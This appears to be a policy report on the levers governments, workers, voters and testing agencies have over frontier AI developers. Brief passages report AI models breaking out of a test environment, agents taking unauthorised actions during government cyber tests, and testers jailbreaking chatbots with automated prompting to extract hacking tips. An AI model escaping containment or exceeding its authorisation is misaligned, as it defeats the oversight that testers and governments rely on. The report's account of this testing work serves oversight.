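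Few countries can build that quickly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate an average of 22 months from approval to running chips in the UAE and 24 in the United States. Most other countries in their comparison take two to three years, and Germany takes the longest. Most would also be small suppliers. In *Datacenter Delusions*, Leicht estimated in 2025 that the EU's planned AI gigafactories and France's larger projects together would supply perhaps 2 percent of the world's computing capacity in early 2027. He put the UAE's best case at 5 to 10 percent, roughly the position of a major oil exporter. Losing a country that supplies 2 percent of its computing would inconvenience a developer but wouldn't stop it from operating.

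The more serious weakness is that a contract with a developer does not bind the US government. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* cites the June directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as evidence that the United States can restrict access for everyone who depends on its models. Leicht replied, while the models were still switched off, that the episode did not violate parity because Americans had lost Fable too.

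That reply is not convincing, because the directive barred only foreign nationals. A developer that verified nationality could have obeyed it by cutting off every foreign customer and keeping its American ones, which is the case Leicht wants to insure against. His better argument is that officials willing to let the whole American public use a model probably do not consider it very dangerous, so they might accept an exception for allies if developers pressed for one.

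Parity on the open market would not cover restricted models such as Mythos. Leicht thinks foreign firms would have to meet American security standards to get those models, including limits on their ties to China. His interviewer cited a Wired report that the June controls were partly a response to Anthropic giving Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that officials suspected of Chinese links. If that is right, hosting a data centre would have given little protection against those controls.

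Compute-for-access could also make developers less cautious, because they would lose money whenever Washington held a model back from foreigners, and their contracts would make it harder to release a model in a few countries first. A host that also wanted safety would have to ask for it explicitly, for instance by requiring the developer to share its test results before each release. Each extra duty raises C, and the host may then lose the data centre to a country that asks only for access.

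### Building public capacity instead

The EU wants to depend less on such bargains. On 3 June 2026 the European Commission presented its Technological Sovereignty Package, which includes the new chips law and a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. American companies control more than 70 percent of the European cloud market, and European providers' share fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022.

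The European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. It would simplify permits and support selected "strategic projects" that are innovative, sustainable or in places with little capacity. It would also sort cloud services for public bodies into four levels according to who owns them, where they process data, whose laws apply to them and how secure they are. Every public body would have to use at least the lowest level, while defence, policing and other sensitive work would need a higher one. The Commission could also buy cloud services and AI systems on behalf of member states, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*.

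Joint buying could give the EU more bargaining power with developers, because 27 governments together are a more valuable customer than any one alone. But the sovereignty levels concern control over data and continuity of service, not model safety, which the Commission leaves to the AI Act. A cloud provider could therefore reach the top level while running a model that nobody had tested for dangerous capabilities.

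European public computing has also been slow to appear. In June 2025 the Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its AI gigafactories, which are large computing clusters with public support. More than a year after the Commission announced the programme, construction had not begun, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. By comparison, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025 and was running about 100,000 of them by December.

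If the EU builds public computing clusters, it can set conditions for whoever trains models there. Mistral might accept a requirement to test its models in exchange for cheap computing. OpenAI and Google would have little reason to, since they have far more capacity of their own. Public clusters would therefore give the EU the most influence over the developers furthest from the frontier.

A group of allies could try to train a frontier model. Leicht puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years and doubts that any treasury would pay its share. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* proposes a cheaper coalition that would share an open model one or two steps behind the frontier, to keep the market competitive. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, warns that governments may then protect a national champion by pushing their own agencies and firms to use worse models. But even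 a second-best model would help in negotiations, because a country with a tolerable substitute can more credibly threaten to turn a foreign developer away.

### Does the money strengthen the firms it should direct?

The AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024) argues that industrial policy for AI mostly expands the power of private, largely American companies. A few firms dominate cloud computing and chips, so public money meant to create alternatives tends to go to them. In the pilot of the US National AI Research Resource, meant to give researchers access to computing, companies offered donated resources on a marketplace alongside government supercomputers. In other programmes the state bears most of the risk while private investors take the profit.

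The institute also links promotion to weak regulation. Max von Thun, one of its contributors, argues that the wish for European champions led some policymakers to undermine the AI Act. A government that has promised voters a successful AI industry will hesitate to enforce a condition that might drive the industry away.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues offer advice that answers part of the institute's criticism, though they do not address the institute directly. They want governments to stop spending scarce public funds on a lucrative industry and offer quicker approval instead. Leicht likewise expects the large cloud companies to pay for data centres abroad. Taxpayers would then risk less money, and the Texas and federal bargains already make companies cover more of their own costs.

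Concentrated power remains a worry, because quick approval is worth most to companies that can afford to fill a data centre with chips, and they will use it to extend their lead. The institute's objection is strongest against benefits that come with no duties, or with duties nobody checks. It is weaker against a lease like the one in Biden's order, which would have required the company to open its models to government testing, though no developer has yet built on those terms.

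## How much influence do workers have?

A developer that can do without a government's land or money still needs people. Its researchers and engineers can refuse a task or quit. Employees of companies that buy AI can bargain over how their employers use it. In democracies, workers can also vote for governments that promise to act.

### The developers' own staff

Frontier developers have few employees for their size and can't easily replace the best of them. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) attributes these workers' bargaining power to high demand, short supply and a shared culture that helps them organise.

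OpenAI's staff used their influence in November 2023, after the board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. They were not asking for more caution, though, and many held shares they were about to sell at a high price. Employees who own shares in a developer lose money if a rule or a pause lowers its value.

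Google's staff made their company more cautious for a while. In 2018 thousands of them protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in February 2025. Reis cites some evidence that workers now resist military projects less. Refusing a contract also achieves less when several rivals would take it.

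#### Pacing the Frontier

Employees of several developers published a joint letter on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories, who did not call for a pause, wanted the option of one because competition stops any single company or country from slowing down alone.

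The letter is hard to describe as workers putting pressure on their leaders, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed it. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, while Meta declined to comment. Neither OpenAI's statement nor Anthropic's committed the company to slowing anything.

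Almost a quarter of the first signatories (267) withheld their names, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier*. That is a high share for a letter with so much support from management.

The signatories also disagreed about what should follow, according to comments quoted in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government stepped in. The letter makes it easier for Washington to propose a common limit, since developers can hardly claim that their own experts oppose the idea.

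#### Quitting and speaking out

A resignation can warn the public, but it also removes a cautious person from the company. The founders of Anthropic left OpenAI partly over safety and started another frontier developer. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and said that safety had taken a back seat to products, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

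That month's departures did change one company practice. Journalists found that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and released most former employees from the agreements. In June, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for protection from retaliation when they raise concerns about serious risks (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*).

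California's SB 53 now gives some of this protection. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer who notices a problem outside those duties may not be covered. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but it gives little protection to someone working in San Francisco.

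Whistleblowers can make punishment more likely. Suppose a government notices one in five violations inside a developer, and each of the three later steps (proving the violation, deciding to punish it and enforcing the penalty) succeeds four times in five. The chance of punishment is then 0.10, below the 0.13 needed for even a local delay in the earlier example. If reports from staff help the government notice half of all violations, the chance rises to 0.26, which is enough for the local delay but far below the 0.64 needed for a worldwide one.

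Unions have achieved less. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 of Google DeepMind's London staff were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union, partly because Google had dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons. Union recognition alone would not settle that complaint, because British law can force an employer to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but not over what it builds or whom it sells to.

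### Visas

Immigration rules determine where scarce staff can work. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022, 38 percent of top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, compared with 37 percent in the United States. American developers therefore depend heavily on people whom the US government could turn away and the Chinese government would like to keep.

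In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 charge, initially for one year, on new petitions for H-1B visas, the main American visa for skilled workers. The charge is about 1.5 percent of what Anthropic earns per employee in a year. A leading developer can easily pay it to hire a researcher, while a university or a start-up may not be able to.

If a worker can't get a visa, a developer can hire them in another country, as Anthropic's offices in London, Zurich and Tokyo suggest. Other governments also compete for these workers. In October 2025 China introduced the K visa, which young scientists and engineers can get without an employer's sponsorship. Restricting visas is therefore more likely to move research abroad than to change how a developer tests or secures a model.

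Visa rules also affect how freely staff can object. An H-1B holder who resigns generally has 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country, so quitting in protest or reporting an employer is much riskier for them than for a citizen. A longer grace period for whistleblowers would give regulators more information without putting any new duty on developers. Governments sometimes restrict staff more directly, as when the US government barred Anthropic's foreign employees from two of the company's models in June 2026 and China stopped two founders of Manus from travelling.

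### Workers whose employers use AI

Most workers can't put pressure on a frontier developer by threatening to quit. FES, a German political foundation, has published a critique of the idea that unhappy workers should leave instead of gaining a say in how their employer organises work. A top researcher's threat to leave is serious, but a company can usually replace someone who answers customer calls. Workers who are easy to replace depend on collective action or the law for influence.

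| Method | Example | Requirement | Who must obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective bargaining | Hollywood writers' contract of 2023 | A studio may not require writers to use AI, and must tell them when material it gives them is AI-generated | Studios |
| Works councils | German councils' say over technology that can monitor staff | The employer must reach agreement with the council first | Employer |
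| Statute | California's bill against dismissal by AI alone (vetoed) | A person would have had to take part in the decision | Employer |

Hollywood writers won their terms with a 148-day strike, and the contract covers only their industry. A German works council can use its legal rights without a strike, but those rights have gaps. In January 2024 a Hamburg labour court refused to let a council block the use of ChatGPT at a company where employees used private accounts, because the employer could not see what they typed. A statute can also cover workers who have no union or council, but Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed such a bill in October 2025, calling its restrictions too broad.

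Workers without scarce skills can sometimes force a company to change its plans. In 2021 the Greek delivery platform Efood dropped a plan to turn riders into freelancers after strikes and a customer boycott. *Nothing Is Inevitable But Class Struggle* uses this case to argue that organised resistance can influence how companies deploy AI. *AI governance under the second Trump administration* finds that US workers increasingly treat AI as an issue for collective action, but warns that Supreme Court rulings could weaken organised labour further.

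All of these rules target the company that uses AI. The developer can often pass the duty on to its customers. OpenAI's usage policies, for example, already forbid customers to automate high-stakes employment decisions without human review. An employer that let ChatGPT dismiss people without human review would probably break its contract with OpenAI, but OpenAI would not have had to change the model.

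#### When the duty reaches the developer

Courts can extend a duty from the company that uses a tool to the company that supplies it. EU privacy law restricts important decisions that a machine makes alone, and in December 2023 the EU's top court applied this to SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. The court held that SCHUFA itself makes the decision if a lender relies heavily on its score. An American court has let job applicants sue Workday, which sells hiring software, as an agent of the employers that rejected them. Neither company is a frontier developer, but a developer that sold its own hiring tool could face similar claims.

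Customers can also refuse to buy. Suppose that German employers with works councils account for 3 percent of a model's $10 billion annual revenue, and that one in ten would reject the model if managers could read individual employees' chats. The developer would spend $5 million on a privacy setting to avoid losing $30 million, but it would not delay the model worldwide for six weeks at a cost of $1.15 billion. Workers can therefore use pressure from customers to get a new setting, but probably not to change how the model is trained or tested.

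Workers have more direct leverage when the developer needs something of theirs. In October 2025, users of OpenAI's video generator, Sora 2, made clips of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent. He took the matter to the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards against copying people's faces and voices. Unions could similarly bargain over whether employers may give developers recordings of union members' work as training data. Unlike the rules in the table, such an agreement would affect what the developer trains on.

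### What voters think AI is doing to jobs

Workers may support stricter rules if they expect AI to take their jobs, but the evidence on jobs is mixed. *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found no systematic sign of widespread job loss, and other work that links AI to higher productivity and demand for labour. It also cites Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who found that some companies had become more reluctant to hire beginners. In an August 2026 update, the three economists reported that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, but they still found no widespread displacement.

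These findings are compatible because a company can stop hiring juniors without dismissing anyone, and the lost jobs are hard to see in total employment. The people affected also have no job, so they cannot strike or bargain.

Surveys don't give a clear picture either. In 2024, 52 percent of American workers were worried about AI's effect on their jobs, according to a survey cited in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026). Those who used AI at work were more pessimistic about their own prospects than those who did not. Yet *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) reports that a majority seems optimistic about AI's overall impact, and that answers vary by age group and question wording. By November, most American voters said in exit polls that AI does more harm than good.

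### The 2026 elections

AI was far more prominent in the American elections of November 2026 than in earlier ones. *The AI Election* (2026), by the campaign group Tech Oversight, counted 136 federal and governors' races with advertisements about holding technology companies accountable, at an estimated cost of $60 million. The group found two advertisements that mentioned Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. It wants Democrats to campaign on this issue, so it has a reason to count generously. WilmerHale reports that candidates from both parties talked about electricity bills, children's use of chatbots and job losses from AI.

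AI did not decide the election by itself. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue, and about three in ten named the state of democracy. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters. The figures differ partly because a voter can have several major factors but only one most important issue.

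Voters had their clearest effect on where developers can build. They rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). CBS News found that most people in cities, suburbs and rural areas opposed a new data centre nearby, as did most Republicans. Such votes can deny a developer a site, but they do not affect what it trains elsewhere.

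#### What the industry's money bought

AI companies and investors tried to influence the result through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan reports that they spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Its rival, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

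The two networks fought hardest over a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The money may have changed who won the seat without electing someone friendlier to the industry on regulation.

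*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the networks changed tactics after the primaries, when faced with opposition from both parties' voters. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge's analysis as relayed by HR NEWS (2026) in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*. The most they spent on any such race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost after her opponent nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

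These defeats suggest that the industry can't simply buy protection from voters, but they don't show that voters want any particular rule for frontier models. Most Republicans backed by either network lost, including those supported by the side that wants stronger safeguards, in a year when Democrats won both houses of Congress.

### Are well-paid workers changing sides?

As Chauhan and Perera argue, the politics of regulating AI can change when AI begins to affect well-paid, non-routine work. Lawyers and programmers who feel threatened, for example, could side with unions in demanding limits on AI.

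So far, workers exposed to AI have mostly behaved as if they expect to gain from it. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a preprint that combines survey and experimental evidence from Western Europe, found that people in exposed occupations were less likely to support redistribution, the left or the populist right, and more likely to support the mainstream right. Its explanation is that they expect higher pay from AI to outweigh the risk to their jobs.

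In the United States, Antoniades and colleagues compared counties in the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections and found that demand for AI workers shifted votes to the left. An increase of one standard deviation in AI job vacancies per unemployed person raised the Democratic vote share by 3.4 percentage points. Moderates seem to have rewarded the party in power for a better local economy, and the new jobs attracted educated workers who already leaned left.

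That study looks at places where AI created jobs, not at people whose jobs it threatens. A Democrat was president at the time, so the results can't fully separate support for the left from support for the incumbent. But both studies suggest that these voters were doing well or expected to, and so had little reason to demand that a government slow developers down.

Chauhan and Perera may still be right about the future. *AI’s Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* shows that forecasts of which occupations are vulnerable differ widely, so many professionals can't yet tell whether they will win or lose. For now, the coalition that has stopped something is made up of people living near planned data centres, whatever their jobs or party. That could change quickly if experienced professionals started losing work, as beginners may have already.

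### Could policy steer developers towards helping workers?

Acemoglu and colleagues want AI that makes human skills more valuable, such as a tool that helps an electrician diagnose harder faults. They think developers build too little of it because customers often want to cut labour costs, the leading firms have built their businesses around automation, and many researchers' highest goal is to build machines that outperform humans at everything. The economists propose nine policy directions, most of which would affect frontier developers only through their customers, if at all.

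| Policy direction | Likely effect on frontier developers |
|---|---|
| Use public spending on health care and education to favour such tools | Through customers; potentially large |
| Build AI expertise in government | None directly, but other measures depend on it |
| Fund research on how people and AI work together | Small |
| Run prize competitions | Only on those that enter |
| Tax labour and software more equally | Through customers |
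| Enforce competition law | Direct: mergers, pricing and business models |
| Give workers a voice, including through safety rules at work | Mostly through customers |
| Protect workers' expertise and creative work from unpaid copying | Direct: training data |
| Loosen occupational licensing | Through customers |

Public purchasing looks the most promising of the indirect routes. American government insurance programmes paid $2.1 trillion for health care in 2023, so their reimbursement rules could create a large market for tools that help nurses do more. Research grants are less likely to influence a frontier developer. The federal government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024, about 4 percent of what Anthropic is already committed to paying within twelve months.

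The economist Joshua Gans objects that he can't tell what "pro-worker AI" is, even after reading the paper. A regulator would have trouble applying the definition, because the same model can coach a junior mechanic or let an airline replace an experienced one, and the developer may not know which the customer intends. A government could more easily apply the definition to a finished tool it is about to buy for a hospital. It would still need staff who can judge whether the tool helps nurses or replaces them, and Acemoglu and colleagues say the United States currently lacks that capacity.

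## What must a government be able to do itself?

Every lever depends on what a government's own officials can do. They have to learn that a frontier model exists, test it, judge the result, decide in time what to do, and enforce the decision. If they fail at any one of these tasks, the developer may not change its conduct, so extra money does the most good when spent on the task the government does worst.

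### What each task takes

| Task | Staff | Computing power | Security clearance | Legal access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn that a model exists | Analysts who follow chip purchases and training runs | Little | Useful for intelligence on foreign developers | A duty to report large training runs |
| Test it | Engineers and specialists in hacking, biology and chemistry | Little if the developer runs the model, much more if the government does | Needed for tests related to weapons | The model before release, including a version without safeguards |
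| Judge the result | People who know what rival models can already do | Little | Needed to compare results with secret intelligence | The developer's own tests and training records |
| Decide in time | Officials with authority and a deadline | None | Needed to read the full findings | A law that says who decides, and on what grounds |
| Enforce the decision | Lawyers and investigators | Little | Sometimes | Power to inspect, fine or stop sales |

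The EU can learn about a model earliest, because developers must notify the Commission of their largest models. Britain and the United States mostly rely on developers to tell them, which sometimes works. By May 2026 the American testing body, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

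Testers learn more if the developer first removes the model's safeguards. When the public version refuses to help with a weapon, a tester can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or the safeguards blocked the answer. Testers also attack the safeguards. Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) use an algorithm that sends a chatbot thousands of prompts, and they got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

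Testers need little computing power of their own if the developer runs the model, but they have to run an open-weight model themselves. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs about a terabyte of memory, so one copy nearly fills a server with eight H200 chips. Testers of AI agents also need an environment the agents can't escape. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that AISI saw agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol take unauthorised actions during cyber tests, though it found no real-world harm.

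Test results usually need interpretation. Whether the jailbreak of Fable 5 was dangerous depended partly on what other public models could already do. Agents are even harder to judge. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that an agent may book the right flight but make a huge mistake in the process, so evaluators have to examine every step it took. He said there is still no standard way to do this.

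### Four agencies

The American testing body was called the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a stronger focus on AI's commercial potential, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). It has had its current name, CAISSI, since 2026.

| Body | Money | Staff | Powers over developers | Work done |
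|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (Britain) | £360 million in backing by May 2026, and £120 million more announced that October | About 100 in May 2026 | None | Over 30 models tested by October 2025 |
| CAISSI (United States) | $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan spread over two years, as of July 2026 | Roughly 30 in July 2026, judging by a comparison with AISI | None | Over 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
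| AI Office (EU) | Part of the European Commission's budget | More than 140 planned in May 2024 | Can demand documents, evaluate models, order recalls and impose fines | Safety questions to about ten developers in August 2026 |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, United States) | $191 million in fiscal year 2024 | Had lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff by 2026 | Can refuse export licences and restrict a model by letter | Suspended two Anthropic models in June 2026 |

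AI minister Kanishka Narayan gave Parliament the British count of models, and Tom's Hardware reported that BIS had lost licensing staff. The AI Office's planned staff included lawyers, economists and administrators, so the number who can test a frontier model is smaller than the total.

Sources disagree about CAISI's budget because only some count the loan. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) gives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* includes half of the loan, for a total of $15 million, and puts AISI's budget at almost six times that. Both comparisons imply that AISI has roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

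CAISI has also had an unstable year. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly out of hostility to his former employer, Anthropic. His successor resigned within months. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, and the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter questioning the reported order. By October the White House was planning to supervise three of the centre's senior officials itself, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

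The US government has people who can test a model and people who can stop one, but they work in different agencies. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before BIS restricted it in June, but Transformer reports that the evaluation had little influence on the decision. Presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders fought over what to do.

AISI can't order anyone to do anything, but it has changed what developers release. It sends its findings to the companies, which try to fix the problems and report back. Transformer notes that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISSI, the American centre. This is stronger evidence for AISI's usefulness than against CAISSI's, because CAISSI may have reported some vulnerabilities privately.

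### A new model every three weeks

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Opus 5.5 on 22 September. A 30-day government review of Mythos 5.1 that began on its launch day would have ended nine days after Opus 5.5 came out.

Some tests take less than 30 days. AISI published findings on an earlier Mythos model six days after Anthropic announced it in April, though its testers may have had the model for longer. The table shows how many testers a government would need to keep up with five developers if each test occupies ten people.

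| Time between each developer's releases | One-week test | 30-day review |
|---|---|---|
| Three weeks | 17 testers | 71 testers |
| Six weeks | 8 testers | 36 testers |

With roughly 30 staff, CAISSI could run quick tests but not full reviews, even if releases came only every six weeks. It could save effort by skipping minor updates, but someone would first have to determine which updates were minor.

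AISI has enough people for most of these cases, but in September it lost access to some of the models. Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to any organisation outside the United States. Then the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI the models they launched on 22 September until American officials had reviewed them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official had confirmed the request.

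On 12 October Narayan said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name the others, so it is unclear whether they included the models launched on 22 September. Even if they did, AISI had waited 20 days, almost as long as the gap between Anthropic's two September releases. Narayan said that when a country relies on someone else's technology, "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any ...", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

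In August the British government declined to rule out making pre-release tests compulsory. A legal duty would protect AISI against a developer that changes its mind, but much less against a request from the developer's home government.

### What slow licensing costs

BIS, for example, has strong powers but takes months to use them. American law gives it 90 days to decide an export licence application or refer it to the president. According to a letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the average processing time rose from 38 days in 2023 to 62 days in 2025.

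Some exporters report much longer waits. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, surveyed American technology companies between January and March 2026. In its April report, *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, 56 percent of respondents said their licences took more than 180 days on average, and more than half said they had lost business because of delays.

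The survey had only 31 substantive responses. Judging by the percentages, about 27 companies answered the question on waiting times, so the 56 percent is about 15 companies. CSIS found its respondents through trade associations that want faster licensing, and two-thirds of the respondents were in the semiconductor industry. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated American Export Licensing Regime Eroding Competitiveness With China* reports similar complaints from a July survey that also had 31 respondents and probably a similar bias. These surveys show that some large chip exporters wait a very long time, but the official averages are a better guide to the typical application.

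More staff would fix only part of the problem. Respondents complained that BIS has too few people who understand semiconductors, but several also said that finished applications for China sit at the last stage until the agency's leaders decide on a policy. The median wait was 210 days for companies that sell mainly to China and 135 days for the rest. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) likewise cites a lack of policy direction alongside staff departures. According to GAO, Congress's auditor, the agencies that help BIS judge applications lack easy access to relevant information, and BIS has sometimes removed agreed licence conditions without consulting them.

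Delays in processing applications can turn a licensing rule into a ban. BIS's November rule on rented chips gives existing foreign data centres 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. A data centre that applied on the first day and waited 210 days would get its answer in mid-June. Data centres may not wait as long as the exporters in the survey, but even an average wait of 180 days would end three months after the deadline.

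Long waits also favour companies with connections. Several respondents said they had hired law firms with personal ties to BIS officials just to find out the status of their applications. Smaller companies can rarely afford that.

BIS suspended Fable 5 within hours, but that is little evidence that it could judge thousands of applications, which takes far more work than writing one letter. An understaffed agency may therefore choose broad prohibitions even where its officials would prefer to let some cases through.

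### Who influences the testers?

Governments need people who understand frontier models, and most of those people have worked for developers or could. AISI's senior staff include former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It pays staff below the leadership up to £145,000 a year, and many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar offers from AI companies. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining, which removed one conflict of interest, but testers who hope to work for a developer later also have a conflict.

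Developers also control much of what the testers see. AISI's researchers do not learn how companies train their best models. Public projects can also depend on developers for resources. Britain's October 2026 budget included £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and companies including OpenAI and Anthropic promised £200 million in credits for their models, according to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*.

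Regulatory capture occurs when a public body comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identified 27 mechanisms by which AI companies influence policy. The most common were shaping the public debate and getting around laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour. The most frequent justifications it found were that regulation stifles innovation, that rules are red tape and that the national interest requires leniency.

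According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, the study used news articles about major AI events. Summit speeches get into the news far more easily than private calls to ministers, so public persuasion may look more common than it is. The study's counts also don't show how often a mechanism of influence changed a rule.

Companies have a formal role in carrying out the EU's AI rules. CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* describes a study by Alvaro Oleart and Alejandro Flores Moleón, who argue that technology companies are increasingly involved in implementing the rules they are subject to. Some involvement is hard to avoid, since a regulator that never spoke to developers would write tests that don't work.

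Governments can compromise a testing body too. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among CAISSI's tasks evaluating American models for danger and helping to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A report that an American model is dangerous would give those governments a reason to regulate it. CAISSI currently can't publish such a report, so outsiders can't check how it handles the conflict between these tasks.

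*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that other industries could capture a central AI regulator. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies may want rules that protect them from AI. This is a good reason to limit a regulator of frontier models to a few severe dangers, since these groups would have little reason to lobby over rules such as a test of whether a model can help someone make bioweapons.

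### Who pays, and who can dismiss the tester?

Private testing firms could ease the shortage of public testers. They can pay higher salaries, and developers would bear most of the cost. The firms' independence depends largely on who can dismiss them.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who can dismiss the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Public testing body | Taxpayers | The government |
| Evaluator invited by the developer | Probably the developer | The developer |
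| Auditor required by law | The developer | The developer, which must then hire another |
| Licensed private regulator | The developer | The developer can switch to a competitor, and the government can withdraw the licence |
| Government inspector stationed at the developer | The developer, through fees | The government |

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. These embedded evaluators could see much more than a tester who receives a finished model, including how the developer uses its models internally. But the Associated Press notes that developers can limit outside evaluators' access and stop using them. No contract for embedded evaluators appears to be public, so it is unclear whether they could publish a finding the developer disliked.

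A developer that is legally required to hire an auditor, as Illinois will require from 2028, can still choose a lenient one. Financial auditing had the same problem. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, and Andersen approved accounts that proved to be false. Congress responded by giving independent directors the power to hire and dismiss auditors and by creating a board to inspect the auditors. A draft of the Great American AI Act would have had CAISSI oversee licensed AI auditors, although developers could have ignored the auditors' recommendations.

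#### Licensed private regulators

*Regulatory Markets*, by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, proposes a larger role for private firms. The government sets a required outcome, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators that show they can achieve it. Companies must buy regulatory services from one of them. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, while the government audits them and can withdraw their licences. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which such regulators would oversee.

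An earlier version of *Regulatory Markets* argued that the government's job would be easier because it would supervise perhaps five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies. That advantage disappears for frontier models, since there are only about a dozen developers. Each developer would also be such an important customer that a regulator might fear losing it. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that regulators could help their customers cheat and that the government would need ample funding to supervise the regulators.

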